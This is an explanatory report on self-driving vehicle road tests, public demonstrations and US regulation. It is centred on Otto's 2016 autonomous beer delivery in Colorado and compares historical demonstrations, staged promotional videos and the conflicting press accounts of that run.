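# Self-Driving Road Tests and Public Demonstrations: The Otto Beer Run, Safety Evidence and Regulation

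## What is the difference between a road test, a demonstration and a driverless service?

On 20 October 2016, a truck fitted with self-driving equipment from Otto, a San Francisco start-up that Uber had bought that August, hauled a load of Budweiser about 120 miles down Interstate 25 in Colorado with nobody in the driver's seat. A professional driver watched from the sleeper berth, the bunk behind the seats, and according to the brewer, Anheuser-Busch (2016), never had to intervene. Otto and Anheuser-Busch announced the trip as the world's first commercial shipment by self-driving truck, a description that could fit a test of the technology, a public demonstration or the start of a freight service.

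The word "self-driving" is ambiguous, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, advises against using it. Some people use it for a vehicle with no driver present, others for a vehicle that no person is driving, and others for any vehicle in which a machine does part of the driving. The beer truck had a driver on board but nobody at the wheel.

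### What the machine does and what the person does

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that, while switched on, do the whole driving task, including watching the road. People still choose the destination and departure time. Engineers usually divide the driving task into sensing, mapping, prediction, planning and control, and the system repeats these steps many times a second.

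In August 2016, an overloaded pickup swerved in front of an Otto truck carrying a reporter south of San Francisco, and the truck slowed just in time, according to Transport Topics' *Otto’s Autonomous Trucks Drive Almost 24/7 to Refine Technology of Tomorrow*. To avoid such a crash, a self-driving system must first detect the pickup. Otto's trucks carried cameras, radar, GPS, motion sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software must then place both vehicles on a map of the lanes and predict where the pickup will be a few seconds later. Eric Berdinis, Otto's product lead, considered other drivers the biggest technical problem because so many change lanes at the last second. Once the software has planned a response, such as braking or moving over, it sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. This step was awkward on a truck because it lacked the electronic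 controls of a modern car, so Otto's engineers had to add air-pressure lines to work the brakes.

Many systems that steer a car do only part of the driving. SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 by how the person and the machine share the task. At Level 2, the machine steers and controls speed but recognises only some hazards, so a human must supervise at all times. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, gives General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise as examples in its study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Ordinary buyers can get both systems in their cars.

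Within set conditions, a Level 4 system does all the driving. If a computer fails or the weather becomes too bad, it must bring the vehicle to a stable stop without human help. Anyone on board is a passenger and may sleep. At Level 3, which is rare, the system drives, but a person must take over on request. A Level 5 vehicle would be able to drive anywhere and in any weather that a person could manage, but none exists yet.

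A Level 4 label gives little idea of how hard the driving is unless one also knows the "set conditions", which are the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which engineers designed the system. Engineers call these conditions the "operational design domain". One of SAE International's examples is a truck that collects parts at a seaport and takes them to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only in daylight and on prescribed roads. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades.

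SAE International treats a vehicle's automation level as a statement of what the manufacturer intends, and holds that no practical set of tests could establish the level from outside. A prototype meant for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a person supervises every mile. A company can therefore correctly label a truck Level 4 before it is willing to run the truck unsupervised.

That supervising person is the safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat and whose job is to take over when the system fails. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which accompanies the state's 2026 rules, describes the test driver as watching the surroundings, the vehicle's handling and the system's decisions at once. A switch from automated to human control during a test is called a disengagement, whether the person or the system starts it. Some disengagements avert a crash, and others happen because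 a careful driver acted early, so a low count can mean a good system, an easy route or a driver who waits longer before taking over. California collected yearly disengagement reports from companies with test permits until April 2026, when it dropped them because it had concluded that they did not yield "meaningful safety insights".

A driverless run has no person on board who could take over, so the beer run does not qualify. SAE International defines the term slightly differently, by the person's role, so a licensed driver asleep in the back of a Level 4 truck would be only a passenger and the operation would count as driverless. The stricter meaning is more useful for judging evidence, because a company that keeps a driver within reach of the wheel has not yet risked operating without one. Even a strictly driverless vehicle may have remote human help. When it stops for an object in its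 lane, for instance, a remote assistant can look through the cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the system to proceed.

### Four activities that look alike

In a closed-track test, engineers put the vehicle through situations they choose on a private road, such as a stalled car around a bend or a dummy pedestrian stepping out. Usually only the engineers watch. The vehicle passes if it meets a standard they set beforehand. A failure means a damaged dummy and perhaps some lost time, since they can change the software and repeat the same situation. However, the test covers only situations that someone thought to include.

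A road test means driving an unfinished system on public roads to find faults and gather data. In the summer of 2016, Otto was doing this almost around the clock with five trucks. The results are for the engineers, who learn little from an uneventful shift. Time's *Inside Otto, Uber's New Self-Driving Truck Division* describes a ride on which the safety driver hit a red button and took the wheel when a broom appeared on the highway, and did so again when roadworks forced the truck to merge into thick traffic. Both disengagements were useful, and a colleague in the passenger seat took notes on what the software had not accounted for. But other people on the road share the risk of such failures without having agreed to take part in the test.

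A demonstration is a run that a company arranges so that reporters, customers, investors or officials see the system complete a trip without a visible mishap. The company picks the route, the hour and the weather. It can rehearse or postpone the run, and can say nothing about an attempt that went badly. This control over what outsiders see separates a demonstration from a road test far more than any difference in the machinery. California's regulators recognise the practice in their 2026 rules, which let heavy automated trucks carry business partners and outside validators for "testing and demonstration purposes".

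A paid service is for customers who want a load delivered or a ride home, and it succeeds by doing the same thing every day at a bearable cost. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When a service this large fails, strangers see it, and the company cannot take the failure back. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic signals in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road, and the company later updated its software. A company can also charge for trips with a driver aboard, so a paid service is driverless only if nobody in the vehicle could take over.

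Crashes in tests and in services also enter a public record, because the Standing General Order, a US federal order in force since 2021, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It does not require them to report exposure, the miles driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. In the IIHS study, which covers 2021 to 2024, researchers found 64 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars that a person would probably have reported to the police, in about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. They also found 50 such crashes involving Cruise, a rival company, but had no mileage for it, so they could not tell whether its crash rate was high or low.

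A single trip can be several of these things at once. The beer run was a road test because Otto's engineers could learn from running an unfinished system on a public highway. It was also a demonstration. The companies publicised it as a milestone, and Engadget's *Uber's self-driving truck company completes a 120-mile beer run* judged the "world first" to be mostly promotional. Otto's co-founder Lior Ron said in an interview for Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Truck Delivers* that Anheuser-Busch paid an average market rate for the load. Ron called the trip "sort of a commercial pilot". The payment made it commercial, but it was not a driverless service, because a driver handled the streets at either end and stayed aboard in between.

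### Who decides what may run on the road

In the United States, no single authority decides when a test may become a service. Federal agencies regulate vehicles and interstate trucking, while states regulate licensing and traffic and grant permission to test.

The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, explains that manufacturers certify their own compliance. NHTSA does not inspect and approve each model before sale. Its standards have mostly covered equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors, and in September 2026 it was still preparing the first step towards a minimum standard for how well an automated system drives. A sister agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), oversees companies that run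 trucks between states, including their drivers' qualifications, working hours and vehicle maintenance.

States license drivers, register vehicles, and write and enforce traffic law. NHTSA's *AV Policy Section II*, a fact sheet from around the time of the beer run, left these powers, along with insurance and liability, to the states. The federal government kept the same division ten years later in its national strategy for automated vehicles (Fischer, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, 2026).

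The arrangement worked when the vehicle and the driver were separate. An automated driving system is vehicle equipment, which the federal government regulates, but it also does the work of a licensed driver, whom the states regulate. If a vehicle driven by such a system runs a red light, it breaks state traffic law, and the violation may also give NHTSA evidence of a defect. Trucking is harder still because FMCSA's rules were written for trucks with a human at the wheel. *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that FMCSA had scheduled a proposal to amend those rules for August 2026 but had not published it when DOT released the strategy on 3 September.

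States have used their powers differently, and California's permits follow the distinctions above unusually closely. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for a light vehicle or 500,000 for a heavy one. The company must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Before these rules, California did not allow even test permits for heavy trucks. Aurora and Kodiak, two developers of automated trucks, were among the first to receive one that summer. A truck bound for several states must meet each state's requirements, which Lockridge counts among the developers' biggest problems.

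### Why highway freight looked like an early use

Otto's founders, two of whom had worked on Google's cars, turned to trucks because they expected to reach the market sooner. They also thought highways would be easier to automate, because a highway has no pedestrians, crosswalks or traffic lights, as Ron put it, and traffic in each carriageway moves one way. Otto therefore aimed to automate only the driving between highway exits and leave the rest to a person. Other developers later made the same choice. FreightWaves' *DOT plots path for automated trucking* reports that trucking developers were designing Level 4 systems for limited-access roads in January 2021, when the federal government published a plan for automated vehicles.

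The commercial reason was to keep trucks moving for more of the day. Federal rules in 2016 allowed a freight driver at most 11 hours at the wheel after 10 hours off duty, so a long-haul truck with one driver, which might have cost $100,000, was parked about half the time. Berdinis imagined a driver who fell asleep in El Paso and woke up nine hours later in Dallas, ready to drive again. Drivers' pay was also one of the largest costs of running a truck, and Anheuser-Busch and Otto also cited a shortage of drivers.

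These gains depend on Level 4. A Level 2 truck might save fuel or prevent some crashes, but its driver has to stay awake and watch the road, so still uses up the permitted hours. Even with a dependable Level 4 system, it would have been legally unclear whether a driver resting in a moving truck is on duty, a question the companies raised in their announcement of the beer run. Highway driving is not always simple, either. The broom and the roadworks were both on a highway, and a loaded truck at 55 miles an hour needs a long distance to stop.

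Letting the driver sleep is also a different business from removing the driver. In 2016 Otto offered to let the driver sleep, mainly to truckers who owned their own rigs, so that the truck could cover more miles while the driver still earned the usual rate per mile. Removing the driver saves the wage, but someone else then has to refuel the truck, load it and talk to police at weigh stations. Otto said a driver would stay in the cab to do these jobs for the foreseeable future.

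## How were self-driving vehicles shown to the public up to 2016?

Carmakers were promoting automatic driving long before anyone could build it. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors carried visitors in armchairs over a model of the city of 1960, where 10,000 miniature cars ran along a fourteen-lane highway and radio waves would supposedly keep them in lane. Göde Both's *Keeping Autonomous Driving Alive* (2020), an ethnography of a Berlin research team, cites Jameson Wetmore's argument that the company gained from this vision without ever achieving it, because the promise of better driving made the cars already on sale more attractive.

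General Motors returned to the idea in 1956 with a film for its Motorama auto show. The car in the film drove itself only on dedicated roads with navigation aids, according to BOKU's *How experiments become futures* (2019), which reports a lecture by Jack Stilgoe of University College London. The film depicted an imagined future, so there was no driving performance to measure. Stilgoe writes in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* that until the end of the century, people still expected self-driving cars to have to communicate with equally intelligent highways.

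### Two long drives in 1995

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University set out from Pittsburgh for San Diego in Navlab 5, a Pontiac minivan with a camera below the mirror. A program called RALPH located the centre of the lane from painted lines, road edges, ruts and the position of the car ahead, and a motor turned the steering wheel. "The researchers handled the throttle and brake", according to the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*.

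The van steered itself for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2% of the way, according to Jochem's recollections in Crowe (2015), *Back to the Future*. The team had built the system in about four months for under $20,000, and sold T-shirts to help pay for the trip. The two researchers wanted to show that automatic highway driving was practical and to gather data on unfamiliar roads. Low sun, shadows and new paving without lane markings made them take the wheel, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015).

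That November a team under Ernst Dickmanns, of the Bundeswehr University in Munich, took a car called VaMP about 1,600 km from Munich to a project meeting in Odense, Denmark. VaMP controlled its speed as well as its steering, and Dickmanns reported two years later that it had covered about 95% of the distance fully automatically, reaching 180 km/h on an empty stretch of autobahn. The safety driver had to trigger each of the car's more than 400 lane changes because it had no view to the rear. At top speed the safety driver also had to look out for distant obstacles, according to Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a page on Dickmanns's own website.

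A year earlier, the same car had carried a guest through three-lane traffic near Paris at up to 130 km/h in the closing demonstration of a European research project. The Odense trip was instead meant to collect systematic information on when the system failed and had to be reset, according to Dickmanns (2021) in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*. The system failed at roadworks, where its black-and-white cameras could not distinguish temporary yellow lines from the white ones underneath, and when other cars cut in close ahead. The team listed six improvements for the next system based on these failures, the most important being the ability to detect its own errors.

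The two cars can't be ranked by their percentages because Navlab 5 automated less of the driving. Later accounts omit this detail. In *The long road to autonomous vehicles*, Freeman (2017) wrote that the van had navigated "without intervention from a human driver" for 98% of the journey, although a person worked the pedals throughout.

The share of distance is also a crude measure. The 52 miles that the Americans steered by hand could have been a few long stretches of fresh tarmac or hundreds of sudden interventions, which would be far more worrying. Dickmanns's figures are more informative because they include five uninterrupted stretches of over 100 km, the longest about 160 km. Even so, readers of either team's results could learn that the machine had failed, over roughly how much of the trip, and why.

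### San Diego, 1997

In 1991 Congress ordered the US Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway by 1997. The department gave the work to a consortium of nine organisations, including General Motors and Carnegie Mellon. The consortium staged a public demonstration in August 1997 on 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 near San Diego. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), concrete barriers separated the lanes from the rest of the highway, and several thousand magnets were set in the road surface for vehicles to follow.

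Eight Buicks drove over the magnets in single file, speeding up, slowing down and making coordinated stops. Two cars from Ohio State University used cameras and radar, with four miles of radar-reflective tape to guide them. Cars and buses from Carnegie Mellon and Houston's transit authority relied instead on sensors on the vehicle to change lanes and avoid obstacles. The people in the driver's seats took their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. Members of the public could ride along, and the organisers surveyed them afterwards.

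The event satisfied Congress's demand for a demonstration and cost about 15% of what the consortium spent in three years. It did not test the main argument for automated highways, that they would carry more traffic. The consortium had estimated that a dedicated lane of tightly spaced vehicles might carry between 2,300 and 11,000 an hour, compared with 2,200 with human drivers, but those estimates came from computer models that left out trucks and intermediate exits, and a demonstration with eight Buicks on their own lane could not confirm them.

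Besides criticising the event, the review committee thought the consortium had conflicting duties, because the government had asked it both to promote automated highways and to judge objectively whether they could work. By the time the committee reported, the department had withdrawn its money in favour of safety devices that could reach the market sooner, and the committee agreed with that decision.

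### The DARPA contests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, judged self-driving vehicles itself instead of leaving that to their developers. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours with nobody on board. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best got about seven and a half miles. One crashed into a fence, another went into reverse after encountering sagebrush, and some never moved, according to a magazine account that DARPA (2006) reprinted in a report to Congress. Route Fifty's *Robot rally puts the pitfalls of autonomous vehicles on display* (2004) reported that no entry "got much past the starting line".

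DARPA announced a second race the next day, and 195 teams applied. Of those, 136 sent in a five-minute video of their vehicle at work. Officials scored the videos, then visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle make three attempts at a standard course of about 200 metres. The scores correlated well with race results. This suggests that a video can be useful evidence when the judges decide what it must show and then see the vehicle for themselves.

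DARPA kept the teams out of the area from July 2005 and revealed the 132-mile route two hours before the race began in October. A crew followed each vehicle with a remote stop switch. Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won the prize, now $2 million, in 6 hours 53 minutes, averaging 19.1 mph. Four other vehicles finished, but the slowest averaged 10.2 mph, which works out to nearly 13 hours, over the time limit. DARPA published the distance each of the 23 starters covered, the shortest of which was one mile.

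The 2007 contest moved to a mock town in Victorville, California, where the vehicles had to follow state traffic rules among other moving vehicles. Six of 11 teams finished, and Carnegie Mellon's came first, according to DARPA (2014). The failures were again easy to see. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* describes reporters and DARPA staff watching a jam form at a junction, where Cornell's car pulled out to pass stopped vehicles and then froze too.

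Midway through the event, the Cornell and MIT cars collided at low speed. The two teams investigated the crash together. Their paper, *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, by Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, traces the causes to the designs of both cars. One lesson was that human drivers rely on eye contact to sort out slow, close encounters, and the robots had no equivalent.

None of this seems to have hurt the field. Stilgoe said in his lecture that the vehicles of 2007 looked pitiful at first glance, but seeing them drive at all made something that once seemed impossible look inevitable.

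### One successful trip

In 2012 Google released a film of a blind man riding in one of its self-driving cars. The choice of passenger was persuasive because he could hardly have been driving. The film also irritated two members of the Berlin team that the researcher Both was studying. One complained that Google was supposedly driving without safety drivers and called it an insolence. The other replied that it was only a promotional video and that Google had to comply with regulations too. The team often searched other groups' videos for clues about whether the system could really do what the footage implied. Even an expert has little else to go on in a film of one ride, because it doesn't show how often the system fails.

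Delphi, a car-parts supplier, released more information in the spring of 2015, when it sent an Audi 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York, mostly on highways. Delphi told the Associated Press that the car drove itself 99 percent of the time (Durbin, 2015). Fox Business' *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* describes two interventions by the drivers, one in weaving traffic at roadworks and one when the car failed to move into a busy left lane. Delphi's engineers also learned that their cameras needed to read more kinds of lane marking, a lesson much like the one the 1995 teams had learned.

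That May, the truck maker Freightliner presented a truck that Nevada had licensed for its public highways. The truck could steer and control its speed on the highway, with a licensed driver at the wheel to take over. The licence made the news, but it did not show how often the driver was needed.

### Tesla's video of October 2016

In October 2016, the month of the beer run, Tesla released a video of a Model X travelling through streets and along a highway with a man in the driver's seat. According to the opening caption, he was "only there for legal reasons", he was not doing anything, and the car was "driving itself". In a Twitter post quoted by This Is Tucson, Elon Musk, the chief executive, shared the video as proof that the car needed "no human input at all". Around the same time Tesla announced that its new cars would have "full self-driving hardware", and Musk promised a drive from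 Los Angeles to New York without human input by the end of 2017.

More than six years passed before the public learned how Tesla had made the video. In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, the company's director of Autopilot software, testified in a lawsuit over the death of a former Apple engineer in a 2018 Tesla crash. Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023, in an article carried by Claims Journal (2023). According to the article, the video showed the car stopping at a red light and pulling away on green, which the system could not do at the time. The car was following a route that Tesla had mapped beforehand. The video did not show that drivers had taken control during test runs, or that the car had hit a fence in Tesla's car park during an attempt to show it parking itself.

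Newser's *Engineer Says Tesla Self-Driving Video Was Staged* (2023) quotes Elluswamy as saying that the video's purpose was "not to accurately portray what was available for customers in 2016" but to portray what was possible. The caption weakens this defence. Musk had reportedly told staff that the publicity would present what the car would be able to do in future, but the caption is in the present tense, as The Drive's *Elon Musk personally oversaw staged Tesla Autopilot video* points out. Companies often show prototypes, and filming one on a prepared route can be honest. The same pictures would have misled far fewer people if Tesla had written that this was a prototype on a mapped route and that earlier attempts had failed.

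### How a Berlin team made its videos

Outsiders usually learn how a demonstration was staged only when somebody has to testify. Two researchers learned about staging by spending time with AutoNOMOS, a project at the Free University of Berlin, and interviewing its members between 2013 and 2015. The team made videos and also tested its working research car, MadeInGermany, in city traffic, with a safety driver at the wheel and a second person monitoring the system.

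One film follows the car on a "mission" to the Brandenburg Gate. It opens with the team posing there with the car, then cuts to the fenced-off forecourt of the former Tempelhof airport. There the car drives around with its driver's seat apparently empty, and a caption reads "It needs no driver". "I ducked and the car was empty", a team member named Thomas told Both. He was crouching below the glove compartment with a finger on the emergency stop.

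The video then moves to public roads, so a safety driver had to be visible. The team dressed him in a white lab coat, filmed his hands away from the wheel, and added a caption saying that he "follows the action". Two observers who had watched the team's ordinary tests knew how much work the safety drivers did to keep those tests safe. The caption left out that work, much as Tesla's later did.

Some of what the video showed was real. The car could detect traffic lights, for example, and the video presents its cameras as eyes that recognise them. Benjamin, the engineer responsible, told Both that finding the lights in a camera image had been surprisingly hard because they were not always the brightest points. He had made the problem easier by giving the car maps that marked the position of each light. A viewer would naturally assume that the car could cope with any traffic light in Berlin,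 including those on unmapped streets.

A second video, in the style of an online tutorial, shows a man outside a hotel calling a driverless taxi on his tablet. The car pulls out of a parking space while a narrator explains that there is no driver inside. The video then shows an icon moving across a map on the tablet, followed by the car arriving at the hotel. German law required a driver on public roads, so the team could not have filmed an empty car making the journey. The video used a simulated icon instead, and viewers imagined the drive.

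The taxi video later caused its makers some trouble when a German television crew asked to film the car responding to the tablet. The software had not been used for a long time, and the tablet's operating system had changed. Even when new, the software had been unreliable. It had sent the picture from the car's cameras to a smartphone only once, and never to the tablet. Two team members decided to ask the former colleague who had written it for help. According to Both, a video makes an ability look permanent, when it may have worked only briefly and depended on one programmer who has since left.

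### What an organiser can choose

Six decisions explain most of the differences between these events, and in a film or publicity run the same people usually make all six.

- The route. An organiser can pick an easy road, map it in advance, practise on it or, as in San Diego, rebuild it to suit the vehicles. DARPA's two hours' notice left the teams almost no chance to do any of this.
- The hour. The Berlin team filmed its city driving in daylight and light traffic. In San Diego the cars had the lanes to themselves, because the organisers had closed them to midday traffic, as Government Technology's *Where the Research Meets the Road* reports.
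- The weather. A film crew can wait for a dry day with the sun high. Navlab 5 was on the road for nine days and met the low sun that its camera could not handle.
- The number of attempts. A film needs only one good take, and the audience cannot tell whether it was the second or the fiftieth. The DARPA finalists had to perform on a fixed day in front of the people who would publish the results.
- The editing. Cuts can remove a takeover or join two short drives into a long one. Stilgoe noted that many online videos of Tesla's Autopilot are speeded up to make the car seem faster, and called such videos "doomed to succeed".
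- The captions. These matter most for what the person on board was doing, because the pictures rarely settle it. Hands resting in a lap look the same whether the driver is idle or about to grab the wheel, and the feet are usually out of shot.

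## What happened on the Otto beer run, and how was it reported?

The idea for the beer run came from Anheuser-Busch, the maker of Budweiser, which contacted Otto in the spring of 2016 to ask how self-driving trucks might help its deliveries, according to CNNMoney. The brewer hired long-haul trucks to carry its beer about 450 million miles a year. James Sembrot, who worked on the company's logistics strategy, told Transport Topics that automation could raise those trucks' fuel efficiency by 20 to 35% and save the brewer $50 million a year in fuel surcharges. Insurance Journal (2016), which carried Bloomberg's report of the run, attributed part of that $50 million to more frequent deliveries. The brewer expected the saving even with a driver still on board.

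Uber bought Otto that August, when the start-up was less than a year old. According to Splinter's *An Uber self-driving truck just made its first delivery*, the price was 1% of Uber's $68 billion valuation, or about $680 million.

### Why Colorado agreed

Otto approached the State of Colorado in late summer. *Written Statement of Colonel Scott G. Hernandez* (Hernandez, 2017), which the chief of the Colorado State Patrol prepared for a US Senate committee, is the fullest official account of what followed. Hernandez explained that Colorado had no rules of its own, so the patrol and the state transportation department borrowed from federal guidance and California's rules. They set performance thresholds that Otto had to pass, first off the road and then on it. Inspectors examined the truck and found no violations. Otto also underwent a safety audit and gave the state details of its drivers'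 training and its insurance. A patrol commander rode in the truck twice, for a total of more than 200 miles, and officials received detailed briefings every week.

The truck did not pass everything on its first attempt. According to FleetOwner, Mark Savage, the patrol's deputy chief, later told a conference of truck maintenance managers that the truck had struggled to stay in its lane near Mile High Stadium in Denver, where Interstate 25 curved through a construction zone. Savage said many car drivers were having trouble there too, but he could not support the project until Otto improved the truck's performance. Within weeks, Otto had changed the system, and the truck followed the same stretch precisely.

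This is the most informative published detail about how the truck drove, and the companies left it out of their announcement. The cars of 1995 and Delphi's Audi in 2015 had also been unable to handle roadworks. Otto may have found a general solution or one that worked only on this curve. Bloomberg reported that the company spent two weeks studying and mapping the route, and a detailed map of the stadium curve would not have helped the truck at roadworks elsewhere.

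Savage also said Otto completed five consecutive off-highway tests without a disengagement. FleetOwner did not report how long or how difficult those tests were, so the number is hard to interpret.

Otto then rehearsed on the interstate. According to CNNMoney, the state overcame its reservations after the truck had repeatedly driven the route with a person behind the wheel who never had to intervene. That probably describes the rehearsals after the repair. Hoyle wrote in the Times of London article *Driverless lorry makes late-night beer run* that the truck had made the same trip "hundreds of times". That number seems high, because if Otto began in late August, even 200 trips would have meant three or four a day until the delivery. Neither article mentions a log of the rehearsals, which would have been better evidence of the truck's reliability than the delivery was.

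Shailen Bhatt, the executive director of the Colorado Department of Transportation, gave road deaths as his main reason for agreeing. He told Werthmann, in *A Beer Run With No One Behind The Wheel*, a report for Denver's CBS station, that about 35,000 people were dying on American roads, and that 548 had died in Colorado the year before. He thought self-driving cars and trucks would eventually bring those numbers down. He also hoped to relieve congestion by moving freight to the middle of the night, when the interstates have room. In KUNC's *Self-Driving Semi Truck Barrels Down Colorado’s Front Range To Deliver Beer*, he gave a business motive as well, saying he wanted private companies to know that "Colorado is open for business".

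Savage began as a sceptic and admitted that he knew more about traffic law than about engineering. He said he was won over because the technology "could save lives". He was also impressed by something he saw the truck do. *Colorado Cops Really Love Otto's Autonomous Beer Delivery Truck* (Sabin, January 2017) reports that a car pulled in front of the truck, and that the truck anticipated, before the car's brake lights came on, that it would slow down. Urbanism Next's *Sciences Academy Panel Sees Self-driving Trucks on Road in Five Years* says instead that the truck detected traffic ahead and slowed to leave a passing car room to pull in. The first version requires the truck to predict what another driver will do, while the second could be a response to slow traffic that its sensors had already detected. An observer in the cab would feel the truck slow down in either case and could not tell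 which had happened.

The officials' reasons were mostly about what such trucks might do one day, but their legal position gave them a more immediate reason to cooperate. Colorado had no law banning or allowing the run. When Werthmann asked whether the driver could legally leave his seat, Bhatt replied, "It's not that it's legal, it's more that it's not illegal". Savage said that the absence of a ban was a main reason for working with Otto. The state might have had no clear way to stop the truck if it had refused to take part, and cooperating got it tests, briefings and a police escort. Hernandez added that officials wanted the experience before they had to write rules.

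### The night of 20 October

Otto wanted clear weather and little traffic. Its staff analysed traffic on Interstate 25 to choose the day and hour, and settled on shortly after midnight on a Thursday, according to Overdrive's *Automated beer run* (2016). Before the truck set off, two tow trucks drove the route to make sure the highway was free of parked vehicles, which are among the worst hazards for a loaded truck.

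Heavy Duty Trucking's *Budweiser Delivers First Shipment Using Autonomous Truck* (2016) describes the driver, Walter Martin, as a professional trucker since 2007. He drove the Volvo tractor and its trailer from the brewery to the weigh station at Fort Collins and on to the southbound interstate. There he switched on the automated system and soon left his seat for the back of the cab.

Four state patrol cars and three Otto vehicles surrounded the truck as it drove, according to CNNMoney. Bhatt rode in one of the patrol cars. Hernandez compared the arrangement to a motorcade and wrote that the driver, engineers and troopers were in constant communication.

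The truck kept to the middle lane and passed through Denver. The convoy did not keep other traffic away from it. Bhatt told Hoyle that the truck had to respond to vehicles passing and merging in front of it, and that it looked like any other truck until someone pulled alongside the cab and saw there was no driver.

The truck averaged 55 miles an hour, according to Fortune's *Uber and Anheuser-Busch Make First Autonomous Trucking Beer Delivery* (2016), which carried the Reuters report. At that speed, 120 miles takes about two hours and eleven minutes, which fits the roughly two hours most accounts give. Martin took the wheel again as the truck neared its exit and drove the last few miles to a warehouse in Colorado Springs.

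Martin could not have responded from the sleeper berth as quickly as a safety driver with hands near the wheel. A truck at 55 miles an hour covers about 80 feet a second, so it would have traveled about 400 feet if he had needed five seconds to get back into the seat. The software would therefore have had to handle a sudden emergency without him. Hernandez mentions that Otto tested plans for such failures but does not describe the plans.

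Anheuser-Busch paid Otto $470 for the load, or about $3.50 a mile. That almost certainly did not cover the two tow trucks and three company vehicles, let alone the weeks of preparation, so it is not a guide to what such a service would cost to run.

### Where the accounts conflict

Reporters and officials disagreed about several basic facts, as this comparison of eight accounts shows.

| Account | Distance in miles | Load | Escort |
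|---|---|---|---|
| Anheuser-Busch (joint release with Otto) | "more than 100" and "more than 120" | a full trailer | none mentioned |
| Fortune (Reuters) | over 120 | 45,000 cans | state patrol "monitored" the run |
| Insurance Journal (Bloomberg) | more than 120 | a trailer full of beer | one police cruiser |
| CNNMoney | 120 | 51,744 cans | four patrol cars, three Otto vehicles; two tow trucks beforehand |
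| Hoyle (The Times) | more than 120 | 2,000 cases | four police vehicles, four Otto vehicles, two tow trucks |
| Transport Topics | 133, of which 120 automated | 51,744 cans | patrol vehicles, number not given |
| Sabin | 140 | 51,744 cans | five police |
| Hernandez | over 120 | not specified | patrol escort like a motorcade |

Transport Topics resolves most of the disagreement about distance. It reported a 133-mile delivery, with the system driving 120 miles and Martin driving the rest. Neither the 140-mile figure nor the 125 miles reported in Business Motoring's *Uber self-driving truck delivers the beer* comes with such a breakdown.

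Guinness World Records' *Longest continuous journey by a driverless and autonomous lorry* later added to the confusion by crediting the truck with 131.99 miles. That is close to the length of the whole delivery, so it probably includes the parts that Martin drove. High Plains Public Radio's *Driverless beer delivery sets Guinness World Record* (2017) repeated the distance and the word "driverless", although it mentioned that a person had to steer the truck on and off the ramps. The American Transportation Research Institute, a trucking research group, confirmed the record. Guinness specifies that no lead vehicle helped the truck navigate, so the truck was not simply following a patrol car.

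The number of cans is easier to settle. Peltz (2016), in *Uber’s self-driving truck makes its first commercial delivery*, quoted Otto's announcement and gave the load as 51,744 cans. That is exactly 2,156 cases of 24, which suggests that the number came from a shipping document. Hoyle's 2,000 cases and the 50,000 cans reported by KQED, a San Francisco public radio station, are reasonable roundings of it. The 45,000 reported by Reuters is too low to be a reasonable rounding, but Reuters had interviewed the two companies on the Friday before the announcement, so an executive may have guessed. Overdrive's figure of 51 cases is implausible because so small a load would have left the trailer almost empty.

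Four is the best-supported number of patrol cars in the escort. CNNMoney, Hoyle and Werthmann all give that number, but all three had interviewed Bhatt and may have got it from him, so their counts may not be independent. Bhatt was in the convoy, though, and in a good position to count. The single cruiser that Bloomberg describes as "in tow" could be the car directly behind the truck, and Hoyle's fourth Otto vehicle could be the truck itself.

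The accounts conflict more seriously over whether the driver's seat was empty, which is the main claim about the beer run. FleetOwner's report of Savage's talk says a driver was "in the seat" and in contact with the police for the entire trip. But the seat was almost certainly empty. FleetOwner's words are the reporter's summary, not a quotation from Savage, and almost every other account contradicts them. Hernandez, who was Savage's superior, told the Senate committee that the driver "retreated to the space behind and between" the two front seats. Bhatt saw the empty seat from a passing car. Urbanism Next's summary of a January 2017 panel that included Savage also says that nobody was at the wheel and that a driver was elsewhere in the cab. The reporter at the later talk may have confused the delivery with one of the supervised rehearsals, or have meant only that a driver was in the truck.

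It is unclear when the police arrested a drunk driver. Within days of the run, Bhatt told CNNMoney that troopers had arrested one on the way. According to FleetOwner, Savage said the arrest happened during a night-time test with a large police escort, before what the article calls "the actual shipment". There may have been two arrests. If there was only one, Bhatt's account is better supported, because he was in the convoy and spoke soon afterwards, whereas FleetOwner's article dates from after Uber had absorbed Otto into its research division.

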